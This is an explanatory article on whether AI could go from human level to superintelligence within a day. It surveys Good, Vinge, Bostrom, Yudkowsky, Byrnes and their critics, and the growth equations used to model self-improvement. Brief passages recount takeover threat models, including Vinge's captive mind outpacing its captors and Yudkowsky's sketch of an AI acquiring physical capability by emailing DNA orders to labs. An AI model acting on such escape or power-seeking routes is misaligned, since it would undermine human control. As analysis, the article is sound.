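# Fast AI takeoff: could a superintelligence emerge within a day, and could anyone predict what it would do?

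## What does the scenario claim, and where does it come from?

A fast AI takeoff is a hypothetical event in which an artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within minutes, hours or days. Writers on the subject usually add that people would be unable to predict what it would do next. Researchers disagree about whether such a takeoff could happen, partly because they use the same words for events of very different lengths.

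The best-known popular version of the scenario takes up a few sentences of Tim Urban's blog essay *The AI Revolution* (2015). In it, after decades of work, a computer finally understands the world about as well as a four-year-old child. Within an hour it produces the theory that unites general relativity with quantum mechanics, which no physicist has managed. Ninety minutes after that, it is 170,000 times as intelligent as a human. Kottke repeated the story on his own blog within a fortnight, in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention* (2015). A reader who announced Urban's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a post also titled *The AI Revolution*, counted 22,000 shares of the first part and expected the essay to become the usual popular introduction to AI risk for some years.

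Urban told the story as something that could happen, so it is an illustration rather than a forecast. He gives no calculation for the hour, the ninety minutes or the factor of 170,000. He also mentions an IQ of 12,952. IQ tests rank people against one another, with 15 points to the standard deviation, so that score would be about 857 standard deviations above average, far outside the range where IQ measures anything.

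Urban describes the mechanism behind the story. Programmers give a system of modest intelligence the goal of improving its own intelligence. It succeeds, perhaps becoming as smart as Einstein, and this makes the next improvement easier to find. It then makes a bigger leap, and the leap after that is bigger still and comes sooner. The weak spot is the assumption that improvements get easier, because the remaining problems also get harder. The story works only if the system's ability grows faster than the difficulty of those problems.

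### The terms

Human-level AI, which many researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do roughly the intellectual work of a capable person across fields. A superintelligence far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Takeoff is the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. In recursive self-improvement, the mechanism in Urban's story, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. If this loop greatly accelerates AI progress, the result is called an intelligence explosion, regardless of its speed.

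A takeoff is hard to time because its start and end are both poorly defined. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets the end point higher than many writers do, defining superintelligence as more capable than large organisations of humans. By that definition, a system might outdo every individual scientist and still need years to outdo a large research institute. The starting point is unclear because a system can be well above human level at one task and below it at others. The report mentions an AI-built proof about the forced Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that is beyond nearly everyone, but also allows that many cognitive tasks may still need people.

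Eliezer Yudkowsky is the writer most closely associated with the fast view. He expected takeoff to last anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts measuring, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

### From Good to Bostrom

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough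 to tell them how to keep it under control. The version of the passage in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* ends just before that condition.

Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. Someone who accepts every step of his argument learns which way things would go after that, but not how quickly, because the argument is the same whether each machine takes an afternoon or ten years to design its successor.

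Good held that the survival of man depended on building the machine early, and he did not mean his prediction as a warning. He expected the first machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry and thought its behaviour would be partly explicable. Machines would design all the later ones, and about those he asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" The idea that people could not foresee the outcome is therefore as old as the idea of an intelligence explosion. Good based it on the fact that machines would do the designing, not on how fast they would do it.

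A mathematical version came twenty years later. Genewein and colleagues credit Ray Solomonoff (1985) with the first discussion of hyperbolic growth in AI self-improvement. In exponential growth, the growth rate is constant. In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises as the quantity rises, so the quantity mathematically reaches infinity at a finite date. Calculating that date requires numerical estimates for the terms in the equation.

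Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, introduced the timescale of days into the discussion. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. Stanislaw Ulam had already recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of ever faster technical progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought that von Neumann still had normal progress in mind, whereas he himself saw superhuman minds as the essence of the singularity.

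He argues for speed by comparing humans with other animals. Animals adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection can work, because every trial has to happen in the real world. Humans run trials in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Minds that could run such trials at much higher speeds would differ from us as much as we differ from other animals. This is a reason to expect acceleration, perhaps a lot of it, but it gives no basis for estimating how many days it would take.

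Vinge asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first such machine appears, and answered that he could offer only analogies, pointing to the rise of humankind. The parenthesis shortens the takeoff from months to days, but he gave no argument for it. For the shortest timescale in the paper, change within hours, he cited fiction, Greg Bear's "Blood Music", which appeared as a magazine story in 1983 and as a novel in 1985. According to the SF Encyclopedia, the technology that transforms humanity in it is biological and has nothing to do with computers.

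Vinge was more definite twelve years later. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (Vinge, 2005), he distinguished between soft and hard takeoffs. A soft takeoff would take years, and people might still be debating afterwards when it began and ended. A hard takeoff would happen in "perhaps less than 100 hours, and without obvious precursors". He saw reasons for the plausibility, "even likelihood", of a hard takeoff. He found it very difficult to be optimistic about one, because it would begin like an avalanche or an earthquake and might be beyond any rational planning.

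In the same talk, Vinge said that the Singularity was not at all a sure thing and described one way it might fail to happen. The effectiveness of software might grow only with the logarithm of hardware power, so that each doubling of computing power would add the same fixed amount. Even enormous computers would then bring rather little improvement, and people would end up with thousands of years' worth of old software but no runaway growth in machine intelligence.

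In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration, and many later writers start from his categories. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one lasts months or years, and a fast one lasts minutes, hours or days. Duration matters because it limits how people can respond. Governments can found new institutions and correct their mistakes over decades, but in a few hours people have only what they set up beforehand. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely and that he could not rule out a slow one. This conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because "fast or moderate" covers anything from minutes to years.

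### How "fast" came to mean months

Bostrom's strict usage is worth keeping because the phrase has since been used more loosely. LessWrong's *AI takeoff*, an entry on a forum that has hosted much of this debate, gives the length of a hard takeoff, or "foom" in slang, as minutes, days or months. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes recalls the scenarios common a decade or two ago, in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or maybe months, using very little computing power. By his account, even the classic version did not always fit Bostrom's fastest category.

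The meaning of "slow" has shifted even more. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano proposes calling a takeoff slow if the economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Doubling in four years means growing about 19 percent a year, which is fast by ordinary standards. This definition also measures something different from Bostrom's. It depends on whether a period of slower growth comes first, so it concerns how much warning people get at least as much as how long AI takes to go from human level to superintelligence. A system that became superintelligent overnight in a laboratory might not affect economic statistics for some time.

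Tom Davidson, who has modelled this kind of takeoff, considers "slow" a misnomer. The Astral Codex Ten post *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that in his model, about three years pass between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. The post compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but you still would not want to try it. Under Bostrom's bands, this would be a moderate takeoff, so people who agree on a forecast of one year can still disagree about whether to call it fast.

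### Four claims in one story

Urban's two and a half hours, with the usual fears attached, bundle together four claims:

1. AI can improve AI.
2. The passage from human level to superintelligence takes about a day.
3. Nobody can respond in time.
4. Nobody can predict what the resulting system will do.

Each of these claims can be true while others are false, and evidence for one may not support the others. The complete scenario requires all of them to be true, so it cannot be more probable than the least probable claim.

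The claim that AI can improve AI is the easiest to accept, at least in a weak form. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that this already happens when existing models create or select better training data for their successors. That doesn't imply that a superintelligence could emerge within a day. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls the idea of AI research going from clearly subhuman to obviously superhuman results in days or hours "simply absurd", because scientific and engineering projects do not work on such timescales. Someone could fully accept this objection and still expect self-improvement to work over years. The track record is also limited evidence, as the critique partly concedes, because it comes from projects that humans ran, whereas in a takeoff AI would do the work. The record is still relevant if the slow part of research is something other than thinking, such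 as running experiments or building equipment.

A very fast takeoff might also happen with little self-improvement. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* attributes to Yudkowsky a route that combines the new abilities AI systems provide with more computing power, and adding computing power does not require the system to redesign anything.

Whether anyone can respond depends on more than the length of the takeoff. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that the world may have to settle major questions much faster than its institutions were designed to, without time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. Even a takeoff lasting six months could be too fast for a legislature. But a day may be long enough if an operator has decided in advance which sign will make it shut a system down, and can still do so when the sign appears. This requires a sign,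 so the phrase "without obvious precursors" in Vinge's description of a hard takeoff matters as much as the 100 hours.

Unpredictability is the easiest of the four claims to separate from the others. Vinge reported that science fiction writers who tried to extrapolate felt "an opaque wall across the future", and they would face the same problem if superintelligence took fifty years to arrive. More time would let people study intermediate systems, which might help, but it would not by itself make a much smarter mind easy to understand. A takeoff of a single day could also produce a system whose aims its makers knew well.

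Most of the prominent current warnings are about AI that improves AI over months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, describes years of advances compressed into "months or less". "Or less" could include a day, but the phrase describes the pace of research, and a few years of compressed progress might not take a system all the way from human level to superintelligence. Even if it did, a three-month takeoff would last more than eight hundred times as long as the one in Urban's story.

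## Why would a machine pass from human level to far beyond it in hours?

The case for a takeoff in hours starts from a ratio in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He calls the effort that goes into improving a system its optimization power, and the difficulty of improving it its recalcitrance. Then:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Grace notes in *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on takeoff speed, that this formula is true by definition. Bostrom gives no units for any of its three quantities, so nobody can use it to calculate a date. It is mainly useful for sorting arguments. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff has to explain why effort will rise sharply, why difficulty will stay low, or both.

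Bostrom thinks the effort put into improving AI will rise as it reaches human level, because success attracts interest and money. He expects a bigger increase at what he calls the crossover, the point beyond which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than the work of others. After that, every gain in intelligence also adds to the effort behind the next gain.

Grace uses Google to illustrate how far an ordinary company is from crossover. Suppose Google lets people find things online 10 percent faster. Its own staff spend perhaps 0.5 percent of their working hours searching, so they save 0.05 percent of their time and make the next improvement 1.0005 times as fast, which is far too small a gain to notice. If Google's products also organised its employees' thoughts, planned their meals and drove their cars, and all of these got 10 percent better at once, the staff might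 become almost 10 percent more productive, enough to start noticeably speeding up further improvements.

More money alone may not speed up technical progress much. Grace looked at renewable energy, where public funding rose steeply around 1980 after an oil crisis, and found surprisingly little connection between funding and measures of technical progress. Some of the progress curves were almost straight. This is a single case involving human researchers, so it applies to the period before crossover, not after it.

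### Why improvement might be easy

Bostrom expects recalcitrance to be high or to rise for most ways of making minds smarter. Better diets bring steeply diminishing returns. People already put enormous effort into running organisations better, yet the world becomes only a couple of percent more productive each year. Bostrom gives three reasons why AI could be different.

One reason could be extra hardware. If the program that reaches human level runs on modest equipment, its owners can buy orders of magnitude more. Installed computing power that a better algorithm could use at once is called a hardware overhang. Human writing is a similar reserve, because a machine that reads quickly and with understanding could work through the whole internet and learn far more than any person knows. Finally, researchers might lack only one key insight. The system would look unimpressive until somebody found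 that insight, and would then improve abruptly.

Developers have every reason to use up the two reserves early. One commenter under Grace's post asked why anyone would have a human-level machine that could read very fast but had not already read most of the internet on its way to human level. Companies have in fact used some of the largest computing clusters in the world to train today's language models, and trained them on a large part of the public internet long before they could do a professional's work. Another commenter suggested that weaker systems might be unable to use such resources, but conceded that one would then have to explain why the ability to use them would arrive so suddenly. The missing insight is harder to dismiss, but any unfinished technology might be one insight away from a leap, and large leaps of this kind are rare.

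Grace set out Bostrom's argument in ten steps and did not think it held. One step is that recalcitrance will not grow much between crossover and superintelligence, and Grace cites no page of the book for it. The argument depends heavily on this step, as *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) showed with a little algebra. Suppose that effort grows in step with intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. But if recalcitrance also grows in step with intelligence, the two increases cancel out and intelligence grows linearly, with no explosion. Recalcitrance could well rise like this if a system makes the easy discoveries first and then has to search longer for each new one.

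Someone who accepts all ten steps can conclude only that human-level AI will probably become superintelligent "within minutes to years". Narrowing that range to hours requires a further argument about how large the returns are and how quickly they come.

### Returns on reinvested thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to supply that argument. He asks how much an AI gains when it uses its intellectual work to become a better thinker, which he calls the return on cognitive reinvestment. He introduces the idea with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, but stresses that he does not mean the comparison as evidence about AI.

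In the Chicago pile, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new neutrons, a number physicists call k. Because k was above one, the reaction grew, doubling every two minutes until Enrico Fermi's team shut it down after 28 minutes. It grew this slowly only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Once k is above one, whether anyone has time to react depends on how long the new neutrons take to arrive.

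Yudkowsky's hard takeoff requires a k well above one and short delays. He therefore expects an AI to rewrite its own code, or to rent or steal existing computers, rather than wait for new chip factories. By his reasoning, a gain of 0.1 percent every hour is a much better investment than a hundredfold gain that takes a year. If each hourly gain is reinvested, the total after a year is roughly 6,300-fold.

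But k might be below one. In many areas of computer science, each further step in performance requires exponentially more computing power. Under those conditions, an AI that used its work to improve itself would gain less and less each time, an outcome Yudkowsky calls an "intelligence fizzle". Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the 2026 warning about months of compressed progress, raised a similar possibility in 2015. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) quotes him as saying that AI research might one day hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity, which human intelligence may face too. This could explain why whales and elephants, which have bigger brains than humans, are not superintelligent. Bengio added that nobody knew enough to offer more than informed guesses.

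Yudkowsky's main evidence against the fizzle is human evolution. Evolution took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and another 1.8 million to get to *Homo sapiens*. If better brains had become drastically harder to produce, the second step should have taken much longer than the first. The improvement also didn't require exponentially more hardware, since a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Natural selection did this through random mutation, without foresight. Yudkowsky argues that if such a poor design process got steady returns, a designer that understands its own workings and gets better at designing as it goes should get accelerating returns.

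Yudkowsky admits that this reading greatly simplifies the fossil record. People chose those three species as markers, and the intervals between them don't measure how much cleverer each was than the last. Selection almost certainly came to focus more on brains as hominids competed with one another by wit, so the pace could have stayed steady even while returns were falling. He thinks a more careful analysis leads to about the same conclusion. He also points out that if returns fell steeply, other species should have had time to catch up, and none has.

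Yudkowsky himself sets out a deeper objection at length. Perhaps most of our advantage over chimpanzees comes from language, which lets knowledge build up across millions of people and many centuries. That would be a one-time gain, because an AI could inherit the accumulated knowledge but couldn't get the same boost by inventing language again. Yudkowsky replies that humans may have only just crossed this threshold. We still can't copy a skill from one brain into another, as AIs could, and it would be odd if so young a species had already passed every threshold. He may well be right, but he concedes that growth records can hardly settle the matter.

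Even if Yudkowsky is right about evolution, the fossils show only that intelligence was not getting much harder to improve as our ancestors evolved. We can't infer from them whether a machine would take an afternoon or a decade to go from human level to far beyond it, and Yudkowsky does not claim that we can. He writes that the period between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence might last months or years, or days or seconds.

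He does predict that slow and steady self-improvement will be rare. A mind working without outside help either gets stuck, because it is not clever enough to find improvements that matter, or finds them and improves faster and faster. Some minds fall in between, but he expects that range to be narrow and any mind in it to be drifting towards faster improvement. Today's systems are a poor test of this, since people and AI improve them together.

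### How much room is there above us?

The argument also requires a great deal of room for improvement above the human level, which Yudkowsky thinks exists. He suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy enough computing power to match the brainpower humanity actually applies to a problem such as designing better AI. A crude count of all human neurons and synapses gives humanity about 10^26 operations per second. Much of that capacity doesn't go into research, because most people are not scientists, and scientists sleep, spend many years in school learning what others already know, and pass on their ideas slowly through speech.

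Yudkowsky cites a 1999 chess game as evidence that human minds combine poorly. Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a "World Team" in which more than 50,000 people took part, and won after four months. But Yudkowsky himself acknowledges in a footnote that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's discussion forum during the game, which substantially weakens the evidence.

Critics have disputed the idea that brains are inefficient. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* describes Yudkowsky's key assumptions, including the one about brain hardware, as mostly wrong, and concludes that there is little or no room for recursive self-improvement. But even a perfectly efficient brain would not be an upper limit on intelligence, because a brain runs on about twenty watts and a large data centre draws millions of times as much. The objection matters more for the speed of a takeoff. If better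 software can't deliver the gains, they have to come from more hardware, and for a takeoff to happen within a day, that hardware must already be installed and powered.

Bostrom also suggests, borrowing from Yudkowsky, that a village idiot and Einstein may be close neighbours on the full scale of possible minds, though we think of them as near opposite ends of the scale of intelligence. As Brundage summarises the claim, the gap between them is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. If so, a machine that improved at a steady pace would seem dull for a long time, then pass from idiot to genius so quickly that people might hardly notice it on the way.

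This is a good reason to expect surprise, but a weaker reason to expect a short takeoff than it seems. If the stretch above Einstein is the long one, a machine improving at a steady pace would need longer to cross it than it needed to cross the human range. The picture supports a takeoff in hours only if the machine speeds up, and people disagree about whether it would. The human range is also not always narrow in practice. One commenter replying to Byrnes pointed out that chess and Go programs took many years to cross it.

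### A thousand years of doggy living

Many people find the speed of computers the most convincing part of the case. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked up by captors who thought a million times more slowly than they did. A mind that much faster than ours would do about 114 years of thinking in an hour and about 2,700 years in a day. A mind 50 times as fast as ours would do only 50 days of thinking in a day, enough to make a decent start on a research project.

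So the size of the multiplier matters enormously, and Vinge picked his million for illustration. The physical argument for a large multiplier is that neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, while a processor carries out billions of steps. Yudkowsky calculates that if people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, they would have made about 10^12 remarks. An ordinary processor from 2013 performs about 10^14 sequential steps in a day. But a single step, such as a multiplication, accomplishes much less than a remark, and nobody knows how many steps a machine would need for one thought. Byrnes, who expects very fast minds, equates one of our days with months or years of their time, which implies a multiplier between the tens and roughly a thousand.

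Speed also has a limit unrelated to hardware, because some insights may be beyond a mind however fast it runs. Vinge asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity" and kept "strong superhumanity" for a mind of a better kind. He allowed that a dog's mind might get somewhere if someone cleverly rewired it first. For a takeoff, then, speed is useful mostly because a human-level mind, unlike a dog's, can at least look for that rewiring.

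Faster thinking would not speed up the rest of the world. Yudkowsky remarks that if astronomers thought twice as fast, they would just be twice as frustrated about getting time on a telescope. He suggests a test for whether a field is limited by thinking, which is to see whether its laboratories close at night. Most do, so most fields are limited by researchers' time rather than by equipment. Telescopes and particle accelerators run around the clock because researchers have to wait their turn to use them. The test is awkward for his own case, since the big computing clusters that AI companies use for training and experiments also run all night, suggesting that equipment is scarce in the field that matters most for takeoff.

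He answers that a clever enough mind would learn more from each experiment and from existing data, and would work on whatever was slowing it down. He pictures a high-speed civilisation locked in a box with a slow internet connection, working out the quickest way to get better hands. That seems right, but in his own sketch of a hard takeoff, the AI gets those hands by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories, and he mentions that some of them deliver within 72 hours. To a mind a million times faster than ours, that would be a wait of about 8,200 years. The AI could still become superintelligent within a day, but it would take longer to gain physical power, at least by this route.

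Yudkowsky also suggested that if predicting protein structures was a purely intellectual problem, molecular nanotechnology might follow very soon. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of most single proteins accurately since 2020, and no such technology has followed. This suggests that getting from prediction to molecular machines takes more work than he allowed for. It doesn't refute him, because he was thinking of a superintelligence that would go on to design new machines, which AlphaFold does not do.

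### Many quick rounds, or one jump

A machine could get from human level to superintelligence in a day by two different routes. The arguments so far have mostly been about one of them, recursive self-improvement in many quick rounds. To fit two dozen rounds into a day, each has to take an hour on average, including the time to test whether the change worked. Training a large model from scratch takes far too long to fit in such a round.

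The other route is a single large jump, in which someone makes one change and the resulting system is far beyond human ability. The system need not improve itself, and the jump takes only as long as the change needs to have its effect. Yudkowsky considered a case in which a promising design does well in early tests and an excited group runs it on a hundred thousand times as much computing power. He saw very little way to estimate how likely that was.

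Byrnes (2025) makes the strongest recent case for the jump. He expects researchers to eventually find a different kind of algorithm, similar to the one the human brain uses and enormously more efficient than today's language models. He does not expect today's models ever to become superintelligent.

Byrnes's evidence is the brain. Its outer layer, the cortex, has something like a hundred million repeating units with similar structures, and he regards it as more or less one general learning algorithm. The instructions for building the whole brain have to fit into a rather small genome, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet people with this same brain design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet. The economist Robin Hanson holds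 nearly the opposite view. In a passage Brundage quotes, he describes intelligence as many separate mental skills, so that "there's no one place to improve it".

Given his premise, Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could run a human-level mind at human speed. He thinks the same card could train that mind from scratch, with about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the leading language model of 2022. He expects only 0 to 30 person-years of further research between the new kind of AI first doing anything impressive and superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, puts the same gap at millions of person-years. In calendar time, he thinks the new approach would go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in zero to two years.

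In terms of Bostrom's ratio, people who expect language models to take off quickly usually assume that improvement is hard and getting harder, but that AI will supply more than enough effort to compensate. Byrnes assumes that improvement will be easy once people have the right algorithm, so takeoff would be sharp even if the effort hardly changed, and self-improvement might shorten it a little further. His premise would also bring back the hardware overhang. Companies have already filled data centres with chips to run language models, and if one chip is enough for a human-level mind, those data centres could run hundreds of millions of such minds.

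Even so, Byrnes does not predict a one-day takeoff. He expects training from scratch to adult human ability to take perhaps a couple of weeks. At the fast extreme, he would not rule out a single run going from the first clear signs of general intelligence to superintelligence within the same week. In that case, the stretch above human level could take days. He also thought the new kind of AI was probably 5 to 25 years away.

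How seriously to take this depends mostly on whether such an algorithm exists and whether its early versions would already be so efficient. Byrnes admits that it is rare for a highly profitable technology to appear suddenly when people could have found it years before, though he gives exceptions such as wheels on suitcases. He also compares the missing algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that no one had solved despite a million-dollar prize, even though the proof might be short. He expects present-day AI to be only a handy tool for people looking for the algorithm.

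Byrnes challenges anyone who expects a smoother path to name an obstacle that would let the new AI do impressive work yet keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. A long reply under his post suggests that the obstacle could be computing power. The first working version of a brain-like algorithm would probably be inefficient and might need a thousand times as much computing power as the brain. Someone would run it on a huge cluster, and it would already be doing large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

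Closing the efficiency gap would then take further research. This seems more likely, because most inventions work badly at first, but that judgment is based on a general pattern rather than knowledge of the algorithm.

### Can a machine think its way past missing data?

Both routes assume that a system can become much more capable through changes to its software, with little new input from outside. Benthall disputes this. He argues that much of what we call intelligence is prediction, including skills such as hacking and manipulating people, and that if a system finds it hard to improve its predictions by changing its own software, there will be no intelligence explosion.

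He models the system as an ideal statistical reasoner. It starts with a prior, meaning the probabilities that it gives to various hypotheses before seeing any evidence, and updates them as data come in according to Bayes' rule. Such a reasoner can get better in only four ways:

- It can calculate its updates more accurately, until they are perfect.
- It can calculate them faster, until it reaches the limit of its hardware.
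- It could do with a better prior, but it has no intelligent way to choose one without learning from data.
- It can get better data, but for that it has to interact with the world.

A system can become more accurate and faster by rewriting its own code, but both gains have a ceiling. After that it needs more hardware and data, and how hard those are to get depends on its surroundings as much as on its intelligence. The abstract of Benthall's paper rejects the superintelligence scenario outright, but Benthall says in the text that the argument is not decisive.

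The caution is justified. We can't infer much from a ceiling without knowing how far below it we are, and a system that starts far below it could improve enormously before the ceiling mattered. The treatment of the prior is also too strict for this purpose. In practice, researchers improve learning algorithms by testing many designs on data they already have, and the better designs learn more from the same data. An AI could do this too. Benthall would presumably count this as learning from data, but it requires no new data, and Byrnes's scenario is about finding such a design.

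Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, addresses a related objection from other critics, that the world is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help much. Sotala accepts that prediction has real limits but doubts that humans are anywhere near them. The best evidence comes from a forecasting tournament about world events that the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran. Its top participants, the "superforecasters", had no special expertise in most of the questions and often worked for only a few hours a day, yet they predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. Sotala also cites research finding that people can usually handle about three causal factors at once when they simulate a situation in their heads. A machine that could handle many more might predict events considerably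 further ahead.

Sotala concludes that AI could still plausibly become a major or even dominant actor within days or weeks, but the support for that timescale is thin. It rests on the lack of any good lower limit on how long the process must take, and on the idea that an AI could improve its software through mostly mathematical work. The tournament shows that it is possible to forecast better than ordinary people do, but not how quickly anyone could improve.

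Sotala's own account of expertise suggests that a takeoff in hours would improve some abilities far more than others. People become experts only where they get quick, clear feedback, which is why weather forecasters are good at their job and why clinical psychologists, on the evidence Sotala cites, often are not. A machine would need feedback too. In mathematics and programming, it can check its answers inside the computer thousands of times an hour, so Benthall's shortage of data hardly applies there. But someone forecasting next month's election has to wait until next month to check the forecast, however fast they think. A system with one day to improve could therefore become vastly better at proofs and code, while its understanding of politics, biology or the people around it would still depend on what others had written before that day.

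## How fast can a loop of self-improvement run?

How fast a system can improve itself depends on how much it gains in each round of the loop and how long each round takes. Most mathematical models combine the two by treating improvement as continuous. These models show what makes progress speed up, but they leave out the length of a round, which matters more than anything else for a takeoff in hours.

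### One equation, three kinds of growth

Let A be some measure of how capable or efficient an AI system is. The standard model is:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The growth exponent, p, controls how strongly a system's present ability speeds up its further improvement. Its value decides which kind of growth follows:

- If p is below 1, A keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.
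- If p is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. This is exponential growth.
- If p is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before. The doubling times then add up to a finite total, so A passes every finite value before a definite date. On a graph, the curve climbs ever more steeply towards a vertical line, its asymptote.

Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite. People who use the model expect it to stop fitting before the asymptote, just as exponential growth describes the start of an epidemic but not its end. The important question is how far A rises before the model stops fitting.

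In this model, the length of the first doubling limits how fast a takeoff can be. Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the last, which is half as long if p is 2 and about 93 percent as long if p is 1.1. All the doublings together take twice as long as the first if p is 2, and about fifteen times as long if p is 1.1. To reach the asymptote within a day, A would have to double for the first time within 12 hours if p is 2, or within about an hour and a half if p is 1.1. Raising p above 2 shortens the total only a little, because the total can never be shorter than the first doubling, so a loop that needs a month for its first doubling can't finish in a day, however large p is.

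### Why the exponent might be above 1

The usual argument for a p above 1 comes from economics. In 1995, Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research turns into better technology:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is how productive each researcher is. The other two symbols stand for things that hold research back.

λ (lambda) describes crowding. Two people who work on the same problem at the same time may duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way, so doubling the number of researchers usually less than doubles their output. If λ is 1, there is no crowding. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use 0.6, which means that twice as many researchers make progress only about 50 percent faster. They add that they know of no good evidence for the figure.

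β (beta) describes how much harder ideas become to find as technology improves. If β were 0, a team of fixed size could improve A by the same percentage every year for ever. With any β above 0, the team's percentage gains shrink as A rises, because its members have already found the easier improvements. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies the same equation to AI software.

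So far the researchers are human, and A does nothing to increase their number. Now suppose that AI does all the research. If A measures how efficiently software uses computing power, the amount of AI labour is the computing power C multiplied by A. Putting L = CA into the equation gives:

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, everything in front of the last A is constant, so the equation is the standard model again, with p = 1 + λ − β. Then p is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, that is, when λ/β is above 1.

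That ratio is the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose the research workforce and A each grow by a steady percentage every year. The boost from extra researchers must then exactly offset the growing difficulty of the problems, so λ times the growth rate of the workforce equals β times the growth rate of A. A therefore grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. This lets people estimate r from the history of human research before any AI has closed the loop, though published estimates for AI software vary, some above 1 and some below. Davidson and Houlden also multiply λ by a further fraction, because research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour, and this lowers both p and r.

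Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a worked example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so that the same computer can then run two AIs. Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last: 2, then 6, then 18. The number of AIs only doubles each time, so the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead takes one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and the whole infinite series takes eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the equation, with no crowding, p is about 0.4 in the first case and about 1.4 in the second.

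A weakness of this derivation is that A stands only for efficiency, so the number of AI researchers or the speed at which they work could explode without any of them becoming more intelligent. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the AIs could also work on becoming more intelligent. That is fair, but the derivation doesn't model the intelligence explosion itself, and unlimited labour might still fail at tasks that lack quick, clear feedback.

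The choice of measure alone can even create an asymptote. Suppose a system becomes perfectly reliable on some date. The average time it works before making a mistake goes to infinity on that date, but its percentage of correct answers only rises to 100.

### When every round takes time

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but real loops work in steps. A system does some research, someone builds the improved version, and only then can that version start work. Ord calls the length of one such pass the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He compares the loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. The equation describes steps that short well enough, but it may describe AI research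 badly, because one step there can last for months.

If every round takes the same time, A can't have an asymptote, however large the gains, because only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. With p equal to 2, for example, the smooth equation has an asymptote, but the same rule applied in rounds of fixed length makes A grow as an exponential of an exponential, which is still finite on every date.

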